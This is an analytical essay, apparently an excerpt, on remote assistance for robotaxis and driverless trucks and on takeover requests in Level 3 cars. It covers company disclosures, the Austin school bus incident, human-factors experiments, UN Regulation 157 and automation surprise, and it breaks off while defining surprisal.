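Much of the public information about these exchanges comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora develops driverless trucks, while Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Nuro and Motional work mainly on vehicles for passengers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares remote assistance to the work of dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because its agents don't follow a trip from start to finish. The letters are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence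 of how the systems are designed than of how well they work.

### One request, from trigger to log

Suppose the robotaxi at the roadworks cannot interpret the worker's gesture. According to Motional's letter, its cars stop safely in such situations and then ask for help. Waymo's cars may ask while they are still driving. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote assistance works only once the car has stopped, because the assistant can't take over the driving. (Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving.) Their claim seems too strong, since a car could ask about an object far ahead while still moving, though a car that needs a new path around a hole will often have to wait for one. In a Tesla robotaxi, the passenger can also request help and talk to the operator.

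Software then assigns the request to a person. Waymo's system matches it with an available agent certified for that kind of question. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialized team in the United States handles collisions and conversations with the police. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, but they can connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them.

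Companies differ in what the remote human can see and hear. According to Zoox's letter, its staff can access the automated driving system's (ADS) visual and audio input and its planned actions. Motional's agents get only the feeds from exterior cameras and sensors, so they can't see or hear inside the cabin. This protects the passenger's privacy, but an agent who approves a path across the center line can't tell whether the passenger is watching the road or reading.

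The car can ask the supervisor a yes-or-no question to settle a fact, or it can propose a plan, such as crossing the center line, for the supervisor to accept or reject. The supervisor may also choose among several paths or draw a new one.

The automated driving system checks the answer before acting on it. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. An Aurora truck that gets no answer carries out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

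Finally, the company records the exchange. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software, and it links the recording to that person's user ID. May Mobility records its assistants' screens and turns poorly handled requests into training simulations. Motional may train its driving software on plans that its agents have reviewed, which could reduce future requests. But if an agent approves a bad plan and nobody notices, the software could learn to repeat the mistake.

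### What the remote human may do

All seven companies state that the ADS normally does the driving. They differ in how far a remote human can go beyond giving advice.

| Company | What the remote human may do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short distance, restart its systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
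| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car has proposed | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, or direct the car to move or stop | No |

Tesla's operators can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and only after every other option has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The low speed is sensible given earlier research by Cummings and colleagues, who concluded that expecting a remote human to take over a fast-moving car within seconds would be unsafe, and that takeovers should be limited to cars that have stopped or are traveling below 10 mph.

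Waymo's tool is for cars that have stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Shi and colleagues describe a category called "remote intervention", which may fit such cases better than either assistance or driving. In remote intervention, a person overrides the ADS for a specific purpose, such as stopping the car or sounding its horn, without continuously steering or controlling its speed.

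### Transmission delay and thinking time

The companies use "latency" to mean the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote center. It doesn't include the time a request waits in a queue or the time a person needs to understand the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the letters and on follow-up questions, gives these one-way figures in milliseconds.

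| Company and connection | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional, car to center | 300 | Not published |
| Motional, center to car | 80 | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Tesla and Aurora | Not published | Not published |

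The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver corrects the steering continuously, so every correction arrives late. The same limit doesn't necessarily apply to a remote assistant, who answers a question while the car handles its own steering and braking. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

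The total time until the car has its answer is

T = t_queue + t_to agent + t_human + t_to car

Suppose an agent is free immediately and needs six seconds to understand the scene and reply. With Waymo's typical delays, the answer takes 6.5 seconds from the Philippines and 6.3 seconds from the United States, so moving the agent to the United States would shorten the total by only 3%. At 50 kilometers per hour, the car would travel about 90 meters before receiving an answer from the Philippines and about 87.5 meters before receiving one from the United States.

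A scene can also change while the agent is thinking. If the road worker changes signals at random, once a minute on average, the chance of a change within T seconds is 1 − e^(−T/60), or about 10% for both locations. If the agent bases the answer on the first image, the car has to check that the answer still fits the scene. Waiting in the queue can take much longer, as it did during the San Francisco blackout.

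### A school bus in Austin

The best-documented public case of a wrong answer happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street had two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus displaying these signals to stop and stay stopped.

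An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo, followed by the car behind it, drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and nobody crashed.

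Waymo had already updated its software to change how its cars responded to school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that some cars had stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved on too early because the software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behavior had triggered the problem. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on November 17, 2025.

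In the January incident, the Waymo stopped for the bus and stayed stopped until a human gave it wrong information. The software update could have worked as designed and still not prevented this.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school bus update on November 9, 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but police don't issue a citation for every violation. It is also unclear how many of the incidents involved a remote assistant.

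### What the question left out

The NTSB quotes only the question and the reply, so the agent may have had other information on the screen. The wording still has several weaknesses.

Asking whether a vehicle is a school bus with its signals on combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, or that it is one with its signals off. The car would drive on in either case, but an investigator reading the log couldn't tell which mistake the agent had made.

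The question also doesn't mention the stop arms. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so someone glancing at the video between flashes may miss them. An extended stop arm is steadier evidence, and if the car had detected one, the question could have mentioned it.

The wording also left out what would happen next. The agent may have treated the question as a routine request to label an object, when the answer would send a car past a bus that was loading children. Asking "Can the car legally pass this bus now?" would have made the consequence clearer, but the agent would have needed to know Texas law to answer. Finally, four other drivers had already passed the bus, which may have made it seem that traffic was free to go.

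The car also has to decide how much to trust the answer. Suppose its software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

The agent still has about a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong. If illegally passing a bus costs $10,000 on average, driving on has an expected cost of about $830. Waiting another minute costs $30 at the earlier rate of $0.50 per second, so the car should stay where it is or ask someone else. A second "No" would lower the probability of error to about 0.1% if the two agents' errors were independent, but people who watch the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

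These numbers are invented, and the NTSB does not report the confidence of the Waymo's software. But caution is unusually easy to justify at a stopped school bus, because the law requires the car to wait and the bus will soon leave.

### Why a collision check misses a legal error

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Markey report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The car's collision check may still have worked as designed. Such a check compares the planned path with the positions and likely movements of nearby objects. The bus was on the other side of the street, so the Waymo could have had a clear path even though passing the bus was illegal.

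In the 2025 recall filing, Waymo pointed out that its cars' ability to detect and avoid people "remained fully functional" while they passed stopped school buses. That ability helps if a child is visible, but much less if the child runs out from behind the bus, which is a danger the law is meant to reduce. At East Oltorf Street's speed limit of 35 mph, a car that brakes instantly at 7 meters per second squared still needs about 17 meters to stop.

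A legal check would have to apply the rule about school buses, which depends on whether the signals are active, the same fact the car had asked about. Hans and Walter explain that in remote assistance, the human's input "merely replaces the perception input", while the rest of the software works as before. Once "No" had replaced the car's uncertain reading, the software had no basis for applying the rule.

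A suggested path is therefore easier to check than an answer about what a scene means. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the path, but they can't readily verify a fact they had failed to establish. Some independent evidence would help. For example, the software could refuse to accept a single "No" if it had detected an extended stop arm in the past few seconds.

### Experiments with remote operators

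To answer well, a remote supervisor needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In a widely used model by the engineer Mica Endsley, situation awareness means perceiving the relevant parts of a scene, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. At the school bus, the supervisor would have to see the stop arms, understand that children are boarding and predict that one might cross the street.

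Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied what people notice when they see a road only on video. Ten participants watched eight driving scenes. When each video stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The study produced a catalog of what people report without specific questions to prompt them. It was too small to estimate how often a trained agent would miss something, but a company could use the same open-ended method to find out what its agents overlook before it writes questions for them.

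In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could handle requests while doing something else. The 34 participants, all with engineering qualifications, worked through three simulated requests. In one, a car had stopped because a puddle reflected the surrounding buildings. In the others, a lane was blocked or the car needed a new route. Participants handled each request by itself, and also while doing an easier and a harder version of a memory task. Even with the extra load, they understood the scenes well enough and resolved the requests quickly.

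The participants were 23 to 31 years old and knew they were in an experiment, whereas a real agent may have to answer a question late in a quiet night shift. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that too few requests can make an operator less vigilant, while too much information can overload them. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's assistants work shorter shifts and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

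Touch may be one way to convey information without crowding the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. They rated their situation awareness higher with touch signals, with or without visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and did not rate their workload higher. These ratings may not match how well they would answer a car's question.

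### Choosing a path or drawing one

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for an operator to guide cars through roadworks on a simulated highway. In path planning, the operator picked one of several paths that the system offered. In waypoint guidance, the operator placed points for the car to follow, and in trajectory guidance, the operator drew the path by dragging the mouse.

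Each of the 23 participants tried every method with one, two, three and four cars asking for help at once, handling 30 requests in total. They had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests in a round. At the standard zoom level, each car needed at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn paths. With four cars, participants therefore had to make an input at least every 10 seconds on average with path planning and every 3 seconds with drawn paths.

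Participants clearly preferred path planning and found it the most usable, though it scored lower on satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the paths. They could handle several requests at once, but performance declined. Real work could be harder, because the simulation had no transmission delay and a session lasted only about 80 minutes.

Offering paths saves supervisors effort but may encourage them to accept whatever the car proposes. The study compared usability, acceptance and performance, but did not establish whether participants would reject a bad suggestion.

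Ordinary performance scores can hide this problem. Suppose 2 of every 100 proposed paths are wrong. An agent who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time, while a careful agent who catches both bad paths but rejects three good ones is right 97% of the time. The careless agent scores higher and probably answers faster, but adds no safety. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. To tell the two apart, a company would also need to measure how many bad paths each agent catches, perhaps by including known bad paths in tests.

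### How many cars can one person serve?

Waymo's figures from February 2026 amount to about 43 cars for each agent on duty. Each agent answers one request and then returns to a shared pool, rather than watching 43 cars. If each car asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, 43 cars would keep one agent busy 36% of the time.

Helping several cars at once is very different from serving many in turn. In pilot tests, Colley and colleagues found that four simultaneous requests were highly demanding. A study of drone operators, *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, found that people could manage three aircraft fairly well but had more trouble with more than six. Those operators had to monitor and coordinate all their aircraft, so the numbers don't transfer directly to remote assistants.

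The safe ratio of cars to supervisors therefore depends on how often the cars ask, how long each answer takes and how likely the requests are to come at the same time. A company could raise the ratio as its cars improve, as long as it keeps enough staff for surges like the one in the blackout.

### What a good request contains

A remote supervisor needs to know what the car has detected, what it is uncertain about, what it proposes to do and how long it can wait. The Austin question described only the uncertainty, and did so ambiguously. The table gives fuller requests for the school bus and road worker cases.

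| | School bus | Road worker |
|---|---|---|
| What the car sees | A stopped bus in the oncoming lanes, apparently with a stop arm out | A worker waving, a blocked lane and stopped oncoming traffic |
| What it doubts | Whether the bus's signals are active | Whether the worker is waving the car across the center line |
| What it proposes | Stay stopped, and pass only if the lights are off and the arms are folded | Cross the line, pass the hole and return to the lane |
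| How long it can wait | Until the bus leaves | 15 seconds before it has to stop at the cones |

The agent can check what the car sees against the video and correct the car if it has mistaken a delivery truck for a bus. The agent can look first at whatever the car is unsure about. Colley and colleagues cite earlier interface research that similarly recommended making the reason for a request prominent, adding information about the road and suggesting possible actions.

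The proposal shows the agent what the car will do in response to their answer. It should cover the whole maneuver, including how the car will return to normal driving. In another experiment that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks. The participants wanted a view all the way around the vehicle, and they were unsure when a truck could take over driving again.

The agent can see from the time limit whether there is time for a second look. The limit also helps the company decide which request to answer first.

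The agent should also be able to answer "I can't tell". If the only options are "yes" and "no", an uncertain agent has to guess, and the car can't distinguish the guess from a confident answer. If the agent can't tell, or doesn't answer in time, the car should take the fallback action named in the request. At the school bus, it would stay where it is.

Each additional item of information takes the agent time to read, so more is not always better. The car's proposal may also bias the agent toward agreement. For high-stakes questions, the car could ask the agent what is happening before showing its interpretation. This would take a few more seconds, which a car waiting at a school bus can spare.

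### Disclosure, overseas staff and licenses

Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help and how often the answer changes what the cars do. None disclosed how often remote staff intervene. The Markey report argues that the public needs this information to judge how autonomous the cars are.

Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not meaningful because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. It also called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies measure assistance differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional published figures showing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages do not show how often its cars ask for help.

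Waymo has a point about raw counts of help requests. A car that asks often may be cautious, and a company that wanted a low count could make its cars ask too rarely. But this is a reason to publish better measures rather than none. Answered requests per thousand miles, the time to an answer and the share of answers that were wrong would be more informative.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo, in a letter dated five weeks after the Austin incident, declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Motional reported none. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with regulators, but such reports might not include an incident like the one in Austin, which involved no collision.

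Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants outside the United States. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driver's license, have good English and complete training on local US road rules. The Markey report objects that a foreign license is no substitute for a US one and that overseas work adds security risks. It also notes that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one. Waymo answers that network quality matters more than physical distance, that its connections are encrypted and that only US staff handle the most complex tasks.

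The difference is only a tenth of a second each way, despite the large percentage. The concern about licenses is more serious because traffic rules and signs vary between countries. But a US license would not have prevented the Austin error. The agent was in Michigan, Waymo requires its agents to be licensed, and the question was about what the agent could see, not what the law required. Accuracy on real questions would be a better way to compare the two groups of agents, but Waymo has not published it.

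### Rules on remote assistance

The Markey report found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Axios reported that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and was preparing legislation. Some narrower requirements exist. Zoox, whose robotaxis operate under a federal exemption, must meet the exemption's training and reporting conditions. California requires training for remote operators, and Nuro states that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits.

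The industry also has a voluntary guide, published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its program against the guide in 2025. The auditors examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the guide. Such an audit can show that a company trains its agents properly, but not necessarily that the questions its cars send them are clear.

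German law is more specific. It requires highly automated vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who steps in when a vehicle signals that it needs support. Hans and Walter note that the supervisor is responsible for compliance with traffic law but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. According to Schrank and colleagues, the supervisor's help may not be time-critical, so the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without it. As of their 2023 study, supervisors needed a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. An engineering degree may help a supervisor diagnose a faulty sensor, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice a stop arm on a video screen.

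China's Ministry of Transport set a minimum staffing ratio in trial guidelines issued in December 2023. The guidelines allowed fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agreed and there was at least one officer for every three vehicles. Waymo, with about 43 cars per agent, would fall far short of that. A minimum ratio provides spare capacity when many cars request help at once, but it would not have corrected the answer in Austin, where an agent was available and replied.

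## Handing control to a person in the driver's seat

A takeover request in a Level 3 car requires much more from the supervisor than a request for remote assistance, because they have to drive rather than advise, taking over perception, planning and control from the software all at once. The request reaches them without a queue or transmission delay, and they can see the scene through the windshield. But they may be reading or answering messages when it comes, and they can't reply "I can't tell" and leave the car to wait.

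### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving on a freeway while its owner types on a phone. A crew has closed the lane ahead, and a worker is waving traffic onto the shoulder. The car can't interpret the gesture, so it issues a takeover request. The table divides the owner's response into stages and gives measures that researchers use, including those in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019).

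| Stage | What the owner does | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices the signal and starts to look away from the phone | Gaze response time |
| Looking up | Brings their eyes to the road | Eyes-on-road time |
| Understanding | Works out what is happening and what to do | Questionnaires, time to a mirror check |
| Getting ready | Puts hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal | Hands-on-wheel time |
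| Control | Steers or brakes, then settles the car on a steady path | Takeover time for the first input; lane position and acceleration afterwards |

These stages overlap, so the owner may have their hands on the wheel while still wondering why the cones lead off the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They report that the time to get hands and feet ready changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time needed to understand the situation depends much more on the scene. The owner has to find the worker, interpret the gesture and check for a truck on the shoulder before choosing a safe action.

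The review therefore measures takeover time up to the first conscious input, when the driver has only begun to control the car. This input is usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads. Their data came from cars with Level 2 driver assistance, whose drivers should already have been watching the road. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The researchers calculated the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about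 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

Part of this result follows from the choice of cases, since a closing gap keeps closing until somebody brakes hard enough. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver's braking exceeds

v² / g

With a gap of 20 meters and a closing speed of 5 meters per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the driver must brake at more than 1.25 meters per second squared to increase it. If the driver does nothing for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 14 meters, the time to collision falls to 2.8 seconds, and the braking needed rises to about 1.8 meters per second squared. A foot resting lightly on the pedal counts as readiness but doesn't stop the margin from shrinking. Someone who has just looked up from a phone would probably take longer to respond than these Level 2 drivers, many of whom had begun to brake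 or steer before the assistance switched off.

### How long drivers take

The standard reference on takeover times is a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
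|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Takeover request, compared with no request | −0.58 seconds |
| Request with sound or vibration, compared with a visual request (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 seconds |

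The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the automation reaches its limit. Drivers with more time use more of it, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean the driver couldn't have acted sooner. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

These figures are averages, but safety depends on the slowest drivers. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual times could be much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 4% of drivers would not have acted after 7 seconds, and about 1% after 10 seconds.

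Drivers may also take over faster in experiments than they would in ordinary use. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants know that a takeover is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times in a simulator, which is practice that an owner whose car asks for help twice a year would not get.

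A budget of 7 seconds is common in experiments, but Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite evidence that it leaves drivers with low situation awareness and may be too short for most of them in real traffic. They propose setting the budget for each situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete a maneuver after the first input. In the studies compared, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. With a much longer budget, a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and return to the phone.

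A company can't judge its takeover requests by response time alone, because a fast takeover can still be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. This doesn't prove that faster takeovers caused the crashes, because a dangerous scene can make drivers act quickly and also make a crash more likely.

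### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 kilometers per hour. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

For a planned event, such as a highway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as road construction, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

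The car must keep driving while it waits, and it may slow down. It must switch off any films or games on its built-in displays immediately, and it must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk maneuver, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. If the car or its software fails severely, the maneuver may start immediately.

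During the maneuver, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared. It must stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach, which may be the shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, or otherwise its own lane. Once stopped, it must not move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the car.

The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is there to respond. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm at least two signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and at most 15 seconds later it issues a takeover request.

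Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but a car at a steady 130 kilometers per hour travels about 360 meters in that time. It needs about another 160 meters to stop at the normal braking limit, so it would have to ask the person to take over about 520 meters ahead to meet the rule for planned events. This is easy when a map shows the exit, but a camera is unlikely to make out a worker's gesture from that far away.

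For unplanned events, the 10 seconds are the minimum wait before the fallback maneuver, and the hazard may be closer than that. If the car detects a closed lane 4 seconds ahead, the car itself must handle the closure, with an emergency maneuver if a collision is imminent. The rule therefore relies on the software to keep the car safe in the same scene that made it ask for help. This is reasonable if the lane markings have faded and the software can follow the car ahead, but much less reassuring if the software has misread the scene.

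### Why unfamiliar scenes are the hardest to hand over

A handover in an unfamiliar scene lacks the advantages of one at a planned exit, where the car can predict miles ahead that it will need the driver, can state the reason, and hands over a task the driver has done many times.

The car may notice the problem late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Even the seven-second warning from the failure predictor that Kuhn tested would be shorter than the regulation's ten seconds. Lowering the detection threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also more false ones.

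The car may not notice that it needs help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that failed without asking them to take over. Each driver met six hazards, including a construction zone and a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 events they analyzed (about 15%). Drivers did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard. The drivers in the study had experience with driver assistance and had practiced with a similar failure, so unprepared drivers might do worse.

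When a detector raises an alarm, it may not be able to identify the problem. A worker's gesture, an odd trailer or a dirty lens can all produce a high novelty score, so the driver has to work out the cause from scratch.

The driver also knows least about the situation when the car asks them to take over. They haven't seen the warning signs or the traffic slowing down, and they have to work out what confused the software while preparing to drive. Most takeover experiments probably underestimate this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier model of takeover times based on six experiments, all with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Drivers can recognize a wreck at once, but they may need several more seconds to make sense of a worker waving traffic onto the shoulder, and the published averages don't include that extra time.

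### Plain alarms, reasons and uncertainty

An alarm that tells the driver to take over might also name the action they should take. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested this with 45 people who watched driving videos and pressed buttons to change speed or lane. They responded about 40 milliseconds faster to alerts that named the kind of task than to generic ones, with no significant difference in errors. A car going 100 kilometers per hour travels a little over a meter in that time. When a word puzzle interrupted the participants after the alert, as a phone call might, the advantage shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. In an unfamiliar scene, the car may not be able to determine which action to name.

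A takeover request that includes reasons takes longer to hear. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared three spoken assistants in a simulator with 39 drivers. The drivers preferred fuller explanations but tended to respond to hazards more slowly with the longer explanations. Drivers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to what a takeover request should contain, although a fuller explanation may still be useful to a passenger who doesn't have to drive.

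Giving a wrong reason for a request can make later requests less effective. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 drivers respond to a talking robot on the dashboard. The robot was always accurate for half of the drivers, but one in three of its statements was wrong for the rest. Drivers with the accurate robot took over faster. They also obeyed more of its requests when it gave the reason only on demand, though this difference rests on very few cases, since drivers ignored only 9 of 240 requests in total. The experiment suggests that a car unsure of the reason should not guess, but it tested wrong explanations rather than unnecessary requests.

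The car can show how uncertain it is instead of giving a reason, even before it needs the driver. The effects of these displays depend on their design. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, a simple symbol with human features raised both situation awareness and trust. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars led drivers to take control sooner but trust the automation less.

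Lower trust is not necessarily bad. *Do you trust me?* cites research linking higher trust to slower takeovers and to drivers not responding at all. A good display would make people trust the car less when it is likely to fail and more when it is not. According to *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, showing the system's overall uncertainty has had this effect and led to safer takeovers. When researchers showed the uncertainty of several functions separately, the effect on takeovers depended on the driving event.

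A gradual display also makes false alarms less disruptive. At the rates in the earlier example, a detector would raise 36 false flags an hour, and a driver who got a takeover request for each would soon stop using the feature. If each flag only changed the color of a light at the edge of the driver's vision, the driver would just glance at the false ones. On the freeway, the light could change when the first cones appear. The owner might then look up, see the worker, and already partly understand the situation when the takeover request comes. However, the owner may learn to ignore a light that changes every few minutes for no visible reason.

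An uncertainty display can't help when the software is wrong but reports low uncertainty. For that case, Wang and colleagues tested displays projected onto the driver's view of the road. One drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so drivers could see that the car had missed any pedestrian without a box. Another drew the car's planned path, and a third showed both. Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their situation awareness by 0.61 points (the overall average was 5.2). The planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combination by about 21 (the overall average was 46), even though drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed.

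The type of display had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over, though the researchers' analysis suggests that the displays helped indirectly by improving situation awareness. The boxes are probably the more useful design for a driver who has to catch the car's mistakes, because they improve awareness without clearly raising trust. But a missing box warns the driver only if they are looking at the road, and the driver of a Level 3 car is allowed to look at a phone.

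## Measuring how surprising a maneuver is

The term "automation surprise" comes from aviation research. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, used it for cases in which an automatic flight system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list the questions pilots ask when automation surprises them, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The crew's misunderstanding usually began some time earlier, perhaps after a mistaken entry or an automatic mode change. Crews usually discover it from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from their displays, for example when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then they may have little time to recover.

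Woods and Sarter found that the risk of surprise is greatest when automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Robotaxi passengers are in this position for the whole trip, because they give no instructions after choosing a destination, know little about the software, and may not be looking at the screen. Surprise matters in a cockpit mainly because the pilot has to correct the aircraft, but a passenger can't correct the car, so the fright itself is a larger part of the harm.

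Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered automation surprise a significant safety concern and described two competing explanations for it. One attributes it to faults in an individual's thinking, and the other to how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The measures below each describe one observer, so they can show how large a gap in expectations is but not how it arose.

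### Surprisal and residual information

To put a number on surprise, researchers write an observer's belief as a set of probabilities and compare it with what happens. Suppose a passenger glances up from a book and sees an apparently empty street. They give a 90% chance to the car continuing as it is, 8% to it slowing down and 2% to it swerving. The simplest measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability P(x) that the observer gave to the outcome x:

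S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

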